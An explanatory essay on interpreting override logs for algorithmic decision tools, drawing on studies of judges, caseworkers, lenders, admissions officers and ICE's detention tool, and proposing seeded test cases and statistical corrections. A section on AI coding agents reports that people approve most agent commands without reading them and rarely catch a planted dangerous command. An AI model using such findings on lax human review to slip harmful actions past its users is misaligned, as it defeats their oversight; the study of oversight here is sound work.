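*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection that compared decisions made with and without a tool, points the other way. When the tool was available, workers investigated far fewer Black children with below-median risk scores, bringing the rate close to that for other children. The investigation rate for all Black children fell by 13 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise. The study also compared later harm among children whom workers did and did not investigate. This comparison does not assume that a high score justifies an investigation, and its results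 were consistent with the other findings.

The two findings can both be true. Cheng's team compared workers who had a tool with the tool alone, while the experiment compared workers who had a tool with workers who had none. Decisions that workers make with a tool could be less unequal than those either would produce alone. A county with only an override log can compare its workers' decisions only with the tool's recommendations, so it could easily credit the workers with an improvement that came partly from the tool.

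### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, sex, employment and criminal record to predict whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years. The state set a cut-off meant to pick out the 25% with the lowest risk and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for them, such as probation.

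Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion and 16% of those it did not. In both groups, judges were six or seven percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines.

Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges spare young people because they underestimate their risk of reoffending, which is higher than that of older people. American law has a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame, because they are impulsive, easily influenced and likely to grow out of crime. Every state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several have lenient rules for young adults. Judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people, which suggests sympathy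 more than a different estimate of risk.

The researchers then tested whether judges were responding to risks that the tool had missed. They built a second risk score with more detail about criminal history. If judges departed from the tool because they had noticed such details, their departures should have matched the second score, but the researchers found no sign of this.

If Stevenson and Doleac are right, the overrides are evidence of systematic misalignment between the tool's goal and the judges' goals. Better data would give judges a reason to change course if they wrongly believed that young defendants rarely reoffend, but not if they accept that a 20-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old and consider the younger defendant less to blame. The tool gives young defendants higher risk scores because youth predicts crime, while these judges count youth in a defendant's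 favour. A more accurate tool would not resolve this conflict.

The conflict affected many sentences. After the tool arrived, the chance of incarceration rose by about four percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It rose by 15 points in a simulation in which judges always followed the tool. Judges often declined to use age, one of the tool's most important inputs, which may also help explain why Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

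The evidence about judges' motives is indirect, though. Neither the official score nor the researchers' own explained more than about 3% of the variation in reoffending, so both could easily miss something that judges knew. Judges' written reasons might help show their motives. Virginia requires them for sentences outside the guidelines, so an auditor could check how often judges mention youth when they divert someone whom the tool rated too risky. But judges don't have to give reasons for imprisoning someone the tool recommended for diversion, because the ordinary sentence also complies with the guidelines.

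Calling the tool misaligned also requires a view about what sentencing is for. Virginia's legislature had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, and it wanted to free prison beds by diverting the lowest-risk nonviolent offenders. The tool served that goal, so by this standard the judges departed from it. By the older standard that punishment should reflect blame, the tool left out an essential factor. An override log can reveal this disagreement, but someone with authority over sentencing has to resolve it.

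Misalignment can also go unnoticed when judges accept the score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) discusses work by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin on how tools and judges weigh youth differently. A judge who sees only the label "high risk" may not realise that it largely reflects the defendant's age. She might then give a harsher sentence because of the defendant's youth, which she would normally treat as a reason for mercy, and the log would record that she agreed with the tool.

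Not all of Virginia's overrides looked merciful. Among people whom the tool did not recommend for diversion, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against an out-group. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities statewide. But in the courts where it seemed to influence judges most, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about four percentage points relative to white defendants', though this estimate is only weakly significant. They attribute the increase partly to higher risk scores among Black defendants and partly to harsher sentences at the same score.

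### Mistakes about risk

Researchers still disagree about how many overrides are mistakes and how many reflect aims the tool leaves out. The difficulty of telling these apart, known as the *omitted payoff* problem, is smaller in studies of bail, where preventing misconduct is often the only aim the law allows judges to consider.

In one such study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. This looks more like predicting risk poorly than pursuing a different goal.

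Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such studies exaggerate judges' mistakes, because judges may hesitate to jail teenagers and young adults even when the law tells them to consider only risk. That hesitation would not easily explain the results of Angelova and colleagues' bail study, in which most judges did worse than the tool within every age group. Leniency to the young may still explain some overrides in other courts. An auditor could test for this by comparing decisions within narrow age bands, where such leniency should matter less.

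### Staff who ignore the tool

Some reviewers disregard a tool in nearly every case, whatever its output, as has happened with Pennsylvania's sentencing tool. Its designers tried to limit the harm from its errors by having it make no recommendation about punishment. According to Law360's *Coin Toss*, it instead flags low-risk and high-risk cases in which the judge should obtain more information.

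Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in the state and reported in 2023 that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Pruss attributed this less to personal distrust of algorithms than to how the courts worked. Counties had different customs about the background reports that inform sentencing, the sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and information about it did not reach judges properly.

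An override log may not show this kind of neglect. A judge who ignores a suggestion to gather more information has not contradicted any recommended sentence, and the sentence the judge imposes looks like any other. Even if the log recorded these suggestions and showed that judges often ignored them, that would be poor evidence that the suggestions were wrong, since some judges may never have seen them.

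Researchers who observe workplaces often interpret such behaviour as resistance. Angèle Christin, who studied criminal courts and online newsrooms, described staff who limited an algorithm's influence by dragging their feet, gaming it or criticising it openly. Albright cites both Christin and Pruss as evidence of a "decoupling" between how people expect algorithms to be used and how they are used. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan argue in *Judging Risk* that people debating whether risk tools are accurate or biased have neglected how judges use them.

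Judges' attitudes toward a tool can vary widely within one system. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey of Virginia judges in which about half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results for nonviolent offenders, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". The tool's influence on sentences appeared to decline over time.

An auditor who knows which recommendations were wrong should be able to tell resistance to the tool from good judgment. Reviewers who reject a tool on principle will override its correct recommendations about as often as its wrong ones, while those who assess each case should override the wrong ones more often. The Allegheny workers behaved more like the second group, at least for scores that were too low.

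People may resist a tool for good reasons. A caseworker might reject every recommendation because she believes the tool predicts the wrong outcome, and she could be right even though her overrides do not vary with the tool's accuracy. Interviews are the most direct way to learn why staff reject recommendations, although those who dislike being monitored may say they object on principle.

### How strong the evidence is

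In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had modest effects at most. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received a tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their decisions contained no fewer errors about reoffending than those of judges who received none. An earlier review pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Another review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but it also found few good studies.

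There is firm evidence that judges override often, but much less about why they do it or when it helps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on these questions as in its infancy. They used targeted searches rather than a systematic one, so they may have missed some studies. Nearly all the evidence is American. The Kentucky, Allegheny and Virginia studies are unusually informative because a new law or a software fault let researchers make comparisons. But each study covers one tool in one place, and none assigned the tool at random.

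An auditor who finds a similar pattern can at least look for the kind of evidence that helped to separate the explanations in these cases:

| Pattern | Rival explanations | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override lenient recommendations more often for one group at the same score | Individual reviewers treat the groups differently; reviewers who see more of that group override more for everyone; the score understates that group's risk | Override rates by group within each reviewer's cases; decisions before the recommendation existed; later outcomes by group |
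| Reviewers often act against low scores | The tool has faulty inputs; reviewers are overcautious | Scores recalculated from corrected inputs; what reviewers found when they acted |
| Final decisions are less unequal than the tool's | Reviewers correct its errors; they follow it only loosely; they act in fewer cases overall | Accuracy within each group; a comparison at the same overall rate; reviewers' decisions without the tool |
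| Reviewers are lenient to one kind of person despite high scores | They misjudge the risk; they know something the tool does not; they have another goal | Later outcomes; written reasons; the law's stated purposes |
| Reviewers disregard the tool in most cases | The tool is poor; reviewers resist it; the output never reaches them | Whether overrides rise when the tool is wrong; interviews; records of what reviewers saw |

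## What accepted recommendations hide, and how to test reviewers

The judges and caseworkers in those studies often departed from their tools. Many other reviewers hardly ever do, and a log with few overrides can be even harder to interpret. Suppose officers at three lenders each override 30 of 1,000 recommendations:

- At the first lender, 30 recommendations are wrong, and the officers override exactly those.
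- At the second, 200 are wrong. The officers skim the files and notice only 30 of the mistakes.
- At the third, 200 are wrong and the officers notice 150 of them. They override only 30, because their manager questions anyone who departs from the tool.

All three logs show an override rate of 3%, but the first lender ends with no wrong decisions and the other two with 170 each. More reading time might help officers at the second lender, but it would do little at the third, where they already know about most of the mistakes.

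### Complying without agreeing

Kentucky's 2011 bail law shows that a recommendation can change decisions without giving the reviewer new information. The state had used pretrial risk algorithms since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before the law added a lenient recommendation, which followed automatically from that level. If judges used the tool only to predict who would miss court or be rearrested, the recommendation should have made no difference.

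Albright found that lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The rise was about 40% for defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk. After allowing for judges who had not consulted the risk levels until the law required it, Albright attributed a rise of 30–40% for these defendants to the recommendation itself.

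Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, such as past convictions or missed hearings. A judge hardly needs a score to see that these people are low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

If the recommendation made no judge harsher, a 30–40% rise means that about a quarter of the lenient decisions in marginal cases would not have happened without it. A log would record them the same way as lenient decisions that judges would have made anyway.

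Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly by protecting judges from blame. In a simplified form of the model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of having released that person > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining that person

The legislature's recommendation lowers the left-hand side, so the judge releases more people even though her view of their risk hasn't changed. Fear of blame can also discourage people from overriding a harsh recommendation. Albright quotes a school therapist who imagined ignoring a tool's warning about someone: "you're just going to let them go?"

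The data fit this explanation but do not rule out others. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or may have accepted recommendations to save effort. Saving effort probably doesn't explain much, since a judge could override a recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

### Professionals with a discriminatory tool

Reviewers may also override a tool freely without exposing its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job, and decided how much money to return to a lender who had trusted them with some.

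The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of them chose unaided, 474 saw a fair model's grades and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended partly on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

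The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as showing algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

The generic model still affected who got chosen. Professionals who chose unaided tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians.

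Professionals overrode the two tools about equally often, so an auditor with only the override rates would have seen no sign that one of them discriminated. It would have been easier to test the models directly, by entering pairs of applicants who differed only in gender and comparing their grades.

The professionals might have been more careful at work, where they could meet the applicants and their employer could face a discrimination claim. They also had a reason to go along with the discrimination in the experiment, since most would have earned more by always following the model. But real employers can create similar pressures. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

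### Missing the largest errors

The override rate can even fall when a tool gets worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as favourite subject and family background, along with a prediction from a statistical model or another person. The researchers let 184 of the participants adjust these predictions.

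The participants adjusted 64% of the more accurate predictions, but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were wrong by at least 26 percentile points. They also made smaller changes to the predictions with large errors. Their final answers were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for people who had to accept the predictions unchanged.

If every adjustment counts as an override, and the least accurate quarter of predictions count as wrong, the catch rate was 60% and the false override rate 64%. At those rates, doubling the share of wrong predictions from 25% to 50% would lower the override rate from 63% to 62%, and an auditor might conclude from the drop that the tool had improved.

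Sele and Chugunova's participants had no expertise and no information about the teenagers beyond the model's inputs. Loan officers with a full file to read may do better. But even reviewers who can look up the right answer catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI output and planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

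The researchers required half of the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also left more correct figures alone. The Home Office's IPIC form would probably have the same effect, because it requires an explanation only for rejections.

Among participants who had answered a survey about AI at least a week earlier, those with more negative views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Two offices with the same tool could therefore have different override rates because one employs more sceptics. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

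### Agreement without influence

Reviewers can also agree with a tool without being influenced by it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 on their chance of admission. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, so chance often determined whether officers saw an applicant's higher or lower score.

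Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, so a log would have shown the officers and the tool broadly agreeing. But when the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The officers seem to have relied mainly on the rest of the application, including essays and recommendation letters.

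The experiment does not rule out a modest effect. Officers admitted about 4% of applicants when they saw the lower of an applicant's two scores. Within the margin of error, seeing the higher score could have raised that rate by up to about one percentage point, which would mean a quarter more admissions.

The contrast with Kentucky may be due to how each tool presented its output. The university's officers saw a score that they could weigh as they liked, with no rule about whom to admit. Kentucky's judges heard a recommended decision backed by the legislature's authority. An auditor who knows only that reviewers usually agree with a tool cannot tell which of these situations applies.

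### Review time as a second signal

The time reviewers spend on each case can help identify accepted recommendations that nobody considered. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence that more than 30 employers gave voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed their hiring tools only supported decisions, because a manager selected the candidates who advanced. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions in practice. Managers often seemed to neglect low-scoring candidates, as in its red-and-green example, and in some cases no one intervened in those rejections.

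The regulator did not conduct an audit, and employers who volunteer may differ from those who do not, so the findings show that the quality of review can vary within a single queue, but not how common the problem is. Suppose a manager reads 200 applications that the tool favours and rejects 40 of them, then rejects 800 low-scoring applications unread. Her catch rate for the 800 is zero, but her overall override rate of 4% could also come from a manager who reads every application and usually agrees with the tool. Timing the two groups separately would reveal that she did not read the 800.

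ProPublica used review times in its investigation of the American health insurer Cigna. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records.

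Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine tests by matching them to diagnosis codes, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. The codes may well have been enough to settle many of these claims, and the 1.2 seconds does not show how many denials were wrong. But with reviews that short, the doctors' approval is no evidence that the denials were right.

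A long review is weak evidence of a good one. Beck and colleagues found that participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), and as long on figures they misjudged as on those they judged correctly. After accounting for other differences between participants, the researchers found that slower people were more accurate but also rejected more correct figures.

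Auditors can set a minimum review time. A lender could time experienced officers as they read several typical files and answer questions about them, and note the shortest time in which anyone did this well. It could then count how many real decisions took less time, separately for approvals and refusals.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as editing files and running commands. Many agents ask for permission before acting. Each request is in effect a recommendation, and a user who rejects it overrides the agent.

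Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Users are evidently willing to disagree with the agent, so either its commands are rarely objectionable or users rarely read them.

Anthropic tested how well people check commands in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

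This is good evidence that people approve many commands without reading them properly. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check that replaces most permission requests. The check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let an AI agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, drew the less reassuring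 conclusion that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

Neither trend shows whether supervision is getting better. Users may approve fewer actions by hand because they have seen the agent do good work, or because they are tired of the requests. More interruptions could mean that users are watching closely or that the agent is making more mistakes. Interruptions may also rise just because users who no longer approve each step have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

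Many interruptions are not objections, either. Anthropic had its own model classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical information. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

Automatic approval also shrinks the denominator of the override rate. Suppose a user rejects 30 of 1,000 requests. If she had let the agent take 800 routine actions without asking and rejected the same 30 of the other 200, her override rate would have been 15% instead of 3%, with no change in her judgment or the agent.

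### Testing the reviewers

Anthropic's dangerous command was a *seeded case*, a test case with a known right answer that an organisation places in a reviewer's ordinary queue. A lender could take old applications, change the names, attach correct recommendations to some and wrong ones to others, and add them to its officers' queues. It could then use the officers' decisions on these cases to estimate the catch rate and the false override rate. The lender should tell officers that their queue contains tests, but not which cases they are, and should make sure no test decision reaches a real applicant.

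The planted mistakes need to resemble the tool's own. If the lender planted only mistyped incomes, it would probably overestimate how often officers catch subtler errors, as Beck and colleagues' results suggest. Each planted recommendation should also contradict something that officers can check, such as a documented income or a written policy, because one borrower's default does not prove that the loan was a bad decision. The tests should be infrequent, because officers who see a planted mistake every hour will probably read more carefully than usual.

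Seeded cases can show that mistakes get through, but not whether officers overlooked them or noticed them and kept quiet. The lender can investigate this by having officers record their own judgment before they see the tool's recommendation. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 1,000 applicants. Officers would approve 150 of them before seeing the recommendation, but approve only 50 afterwards. The override rate is 5%, although officers initially disagreed with the tool in 15% of cases. In the other 100 cases they followed the tool, perhaps because it was right or because they didn't want to contradict it. A blind second review of those 100 files would help show which.

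Recording a judgment first can also change the final decision. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments in which people judged simulated defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice did more damage when participants saw it before making their own judgment. A lender that began asking officers to record their judgments first might therefore see its override rate rise even though the tool was no worse. Some officers might also stick to a first answer that was wrong. To learn how officers normally behave, the lender should use this step only in a random sample of cases.

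Another test is to withhold the recommendation at random. Among applicants whom the tool would refuse, officers might approve 25% when they cannot see the recommendation and 10% when they can. The recommendation then changes the outcome from approval to refusal for about 15 of every 100 such applicants. The other 75 refusals would have happened anyway. This test requires nothing unusual from officers, but it cannot show which 15 applicants the recommendation affected.

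If a lender's officers can decide competently without a recommendation, withholding it is easier to justify than showing a false one, because it misleads no one. Lee and colleagues considered it unethical to deliberately give officers scores that put some applicants at a disadvantage, so they used two models of similar quality.

The ICO's optional "mystery shopping" exercise deliberately gives misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the AI. A lender might use a seeded case in which the tool wrongly recommends refusal, and falsely tell any officer who overrides it that the tool has rechecked the file and confirmed its recommendation. An officer who then backs down has noticed the mistake but won't insist on correcting it, like the officers at the third lender. The lender should never try this on a live application, because the applicant could be wrongly refused a loan. Even in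 test cases, officers who learn of the deception may start to doubt genuine warnings.

### Calculating the tool's error rate

Once an auditor has estimated the catch rate and the false override rate, the ordinary override log becomes much more useful. Rearranging the override equation gives:

tool error rate = (override rate − false override rate) ÷ (catch rate − false override rate)

For groups A and B in the earlier example, whose catch rates were 80% and 30%, the formula gives:

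Group A: (12.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 10%

Group B: (12.5% − 5%) ÷ (30% − 5%) = 30%

The formula recovers the difference that the equal override rates hid. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Here the reviewer corresponds to the test, and a wrong recommendation corresponds to the disease.

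The estimate is only as precise as its inputs. Let *e* be the tool error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the standard errors of the override rate, the catch rate and the false override rate, then approximately:

standard error of *e* = √(*s*₁² + *e*²*s*₂² + (1 − *e*)²*s*₃²) ÷ |*c* − *f*|

Suppose the auditor has 4,000 ordinary recommendations for each group, and has seeded 200 wrong and 200 correct ones. The 95% range for the tool's error rate is then about 6% to 14% in group A and 18% to 42% in group B. Group B's range is much wider because reviewers in that group are worse at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, but the tool is still clearly less accurate for group B.

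If reviewers override right and wrong recommendations equally often, the formula divides by zero. When the two rates are close, small input errors greatly change the result. For example, suppose users of Anthropic's agent catch 13.6% of bad commands, as the testers did, and reject 3% of all requests. The formula then implies that 8.6% of the agent's commands are bad if users also reject 2% of good commands, but only about 0.9% if they reject 2.9% of good commands. To choose between these answers, an auditor would have to measure the false override rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

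The formula can also give a precise but wrong answer if the seeded mistakes are unlike the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of confused digits. With the same override rate of 12.5% and false override rate of 5%, that catch rate gives a tool error rate of about 10%. If most of the tool's real mistakes were of the kind that participants caught only 31% of the time, the true error rate would be about 29%.

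Catch rates from one group or period may not apply to another. If the auditor used the average catch rate of 55% for groups A and B, the formula would give 15% for each and hide the gap again. A catch rate from the first hour of a shift may be too high for the last hour if loan officers tire, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

Finally, the formula assumes that whoever decides which seeded recommendations are wrong is using the right standard. Suppose Virginia's sentencing officials had tested judges with cases whose right answers depended only on the risk of reoffending. A judge who spared a high-risk 20-year-old because of his youth would have made a false override by that standard. If the tool had the wrong goal, the correction would count the judge's objection as an error and fail to detect the misalignment.

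## What happens when organisations act on override data

A lender that finds many overrides in its log can change the tool to recommend what officers already decide. The override rate will then fall, whether or not the officers were right.

### Retraining on reviewers' decisions

To build a score, developers give a training program thousands of past cases. Each case contains facts about an applicant and a label, which is the answer the score should predict. The program adjusts the weight of each fact until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The score therefore predicts repayment if the labels record who repaid, but if they record what officers decided, it predicts officers' decisions, and a prejudiced refusal counts as a correct answer.

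Suppose 1,000 renters score just above a lender's cut-off, and 900 of them would repay. The tool recommends lending to all of them, but officers distrust renters and refuse 600. The officers cannot tell which ones would default, so they turn away about 540 reliable applicants. The lender then retrains the tool on these decisions. Because officers usually refused such applicants, the new tool recommends refusing all 1,000. Some officers who used to lend to renters now defer to the tool, and only 200 renters get loans. The override rate has fallen from 60% to 20%, but the lender now turns away about 720 reliable applicants. Removing housing status from the inputs may not help, because an applicant's address can indicate whether they rent.

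Retraining on good overrides can also introduce errors into the tool. The car-loan officer relied on a hospital letter, but the training data shows only that he approved someone with late payments. With enough cases like this, the new score would penalise late payments less in general, including for people who were never ill. The lender would do better to add information about illness to the tool's inputs.

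Acceptances also cause problems, because when an officer accepts a wrong recommendation without reading the file, the recommendation enters the training data as a correct answer. The ICO warns in its toolkit that reviewers' inappropriate actions may corrupt an AI system and introduce errors it would not otherwise have had.

### How ICE rescored its detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since January 2013. The tool adds up points for a migrant's danger to the public and risk of fleeing, and rates each risk as low, medium or high. At first it could recommend release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or refer the case to a supervisor without a recommendation. An officer records whether they agree with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. ICE sets the points by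 hand, so it does not retrain the tool as a lender might, but it has used overrides in a similar way.

The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), the watchdog for ICE's parent department, published these figures for July 2012 to December 2013:

| Tool's recommendation | Detained without bond | Detained, eligible for bond | Released under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 |
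| Detain, eligible for bond | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 |
| Release | 252 | 267 | 1,039 |
| None (supervisor decides) | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 |

Staff overrode 49,861 recommendations. The watchdog gave the override rate as 21.9%, but its denominator included the 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation. Without them, the rate is 26.8%. About 87% of the overrides were harsher than the recommendation, and in nearly all of these, staff denied bond to someone the tool had classified as eligible for it.

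Many of these overrides reflected office policy more than judgments about individuals. According to internal documents cited in *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), the two main causes in early 2013 were a fast-track deportation procedure, for which supervisors denied bond, and drink-driving. Some field offices automatically detained anyone with a drink-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE let the offices keep their policies and planned to change the scores if necessary.

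In January 2014, ICE changed the tool's scoring. It told field offices in a memo that the new scoring would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions staff were already making, so supervisors would need fewer overrides. ICE lowered the maximum score for a low danger rating from four points to three and treated possession of most drugs as a more serious offence. The tool could no longer recommend release for someone with one such conviction in the past five years. Other changes were more lenient. For example, petty theft counted for less, and family ties lowered the assessed risk of flight more than before.

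The override rate fell to 7.6% between January and August 2014, or about 9% excluding cases that had no recommendation. Evans and Koulish found that ICE had based the changes on supervisors' decisions, without evidence that people previously rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes. The lower rate therefore shows that staff agreed with the tool more often, but not that either assessed risk more accurately.

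The DHS Office of Inspector General made a similar criticism, saying that ICE measured whether recommendations matched "the decisions officers would already make". ICE replied that it mainly wanted detention decisions to be consistent, transparent and in line with its policies. By that standard, closer agreement between the tool and officers may count as success, but the tool still presented its results as levels of risk.

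The new scores also removed evidence. Previously, a supervisor who detained a low-risk person with one drug conviction might have had to override a release recommendation and explain why. Afterwards, the supervisor could make the same decision without leaving an override or an explanation for auditors to review.

### Removing the release recommendation

ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015 and the release recommendation on 5 June 2017. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

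It is less clear what part overrides played in the 2017 change. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, argue that the change began when officers started disagreeing with the tool in February 2017. According to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, however, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the "release" recommendation to align the tool with an executive order on border security. President Trump had signed that order in January, so it could have prompted both the officers' disagreements and the change to the tool.

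Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers' disagreements had already risen before the 2016 election. The share of recommendations that officers disputed rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the election approached, although ICE was using the same version of the tool. The officers' union had endorsed Trump, but disagreement also varied with officers' caseloads, so politics may not explain the whole rise. Even so, a tool retrained on decisions from those months could have learned from officers' reactions to the campaign as well as from the facts in migrants' files.

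Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after 5 June 2017 to isolate the effect of the change. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. ICE had also altered the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer far fewer cases to supervisors, so Hausman could not say how much each change contributed.

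The tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, yet officers overrode it only slightly more often than before. When they decided to release someone, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. If officers had been weighing each case independently, removing one of the tool's possible recommendations should have led to many more overrides. The low override rate was therefore a sign of deference and poor evidence that the recommendations were right.

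### Using better labels

A lender can avoid copying its officers' mistakes by retraining on verified outcomes, such as repayment, with some adjustment for the applicants it refused. Where outcomes are missing or slow to arrive, it can have independent reviewers decide a sample of cases afresh and use their decisions as labels. The sample should include cases where officers accepted the model's recommendation, as well as overrides. If the lender re-reviews half of the overrides but only one in 20 acceptances, each re-reviewed override should count as two cases in training and each re-reviewed acceptance as 20. Otherwise, overrides would be heavily overrepresented in the training data.

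The new reviewers should come from outside the office, in case its officers share a prejudice. Giving more weight to skilled officers' overrides, as some clinical AI researchers propose, would reduce careless mistakes but might leave a shared prejudice in place. The Boston hospitals took a safer approach with their broken alerts by checking clinicians' complaints against patients' charts before changing a rule.

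The developers also need to test the new tool against verified answers, using cases they kept out of the training data. If they test it against officers' decisions, a tool that copies the officers' prejudice will pass.

ICE had some evidence it could have used, but the inspector general noted that headquarters did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended release, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people whom ICE had refused to release. The judges' decisions are a partly independent check, because judges do not see the tool's assessment. According to Evans and Koulish, judges had denied bond in about 54% of hearings since 2001 and granted it in the rest. But detainees have to request a hearing, and many have no lawyer to help them, so the people who get hearings may differ from those who do not.

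### Targets for override rates

An organisation may instead try to change its reviewers' behaviour by setting a target for their override rate. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and an officer overrides 80 of the wrong recommendations and 45 correct ones. That leaves 65 wrong final decisions. Her manager then limits her to 60 overrides. If she cuts sound and mistaken overrides in equal proportion, she will end with about 83 wrong decisions. She could do better by cutting the 45 mistaken overrides first, but she probably made them because she could not tell they were mistaken.

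A minimum override rate can also do harm. A lender worried about rubber-stamping might require officers to override at least 10% of recommendations. If the tool is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases and an officer has already corrected all 40, she must make another 60 overrides to meet the minimum, all of them mistakes. She might choose them at random or pick borderline applications where nobody can easily prove her wrong, and the log would then look like evidence of independent judgement.

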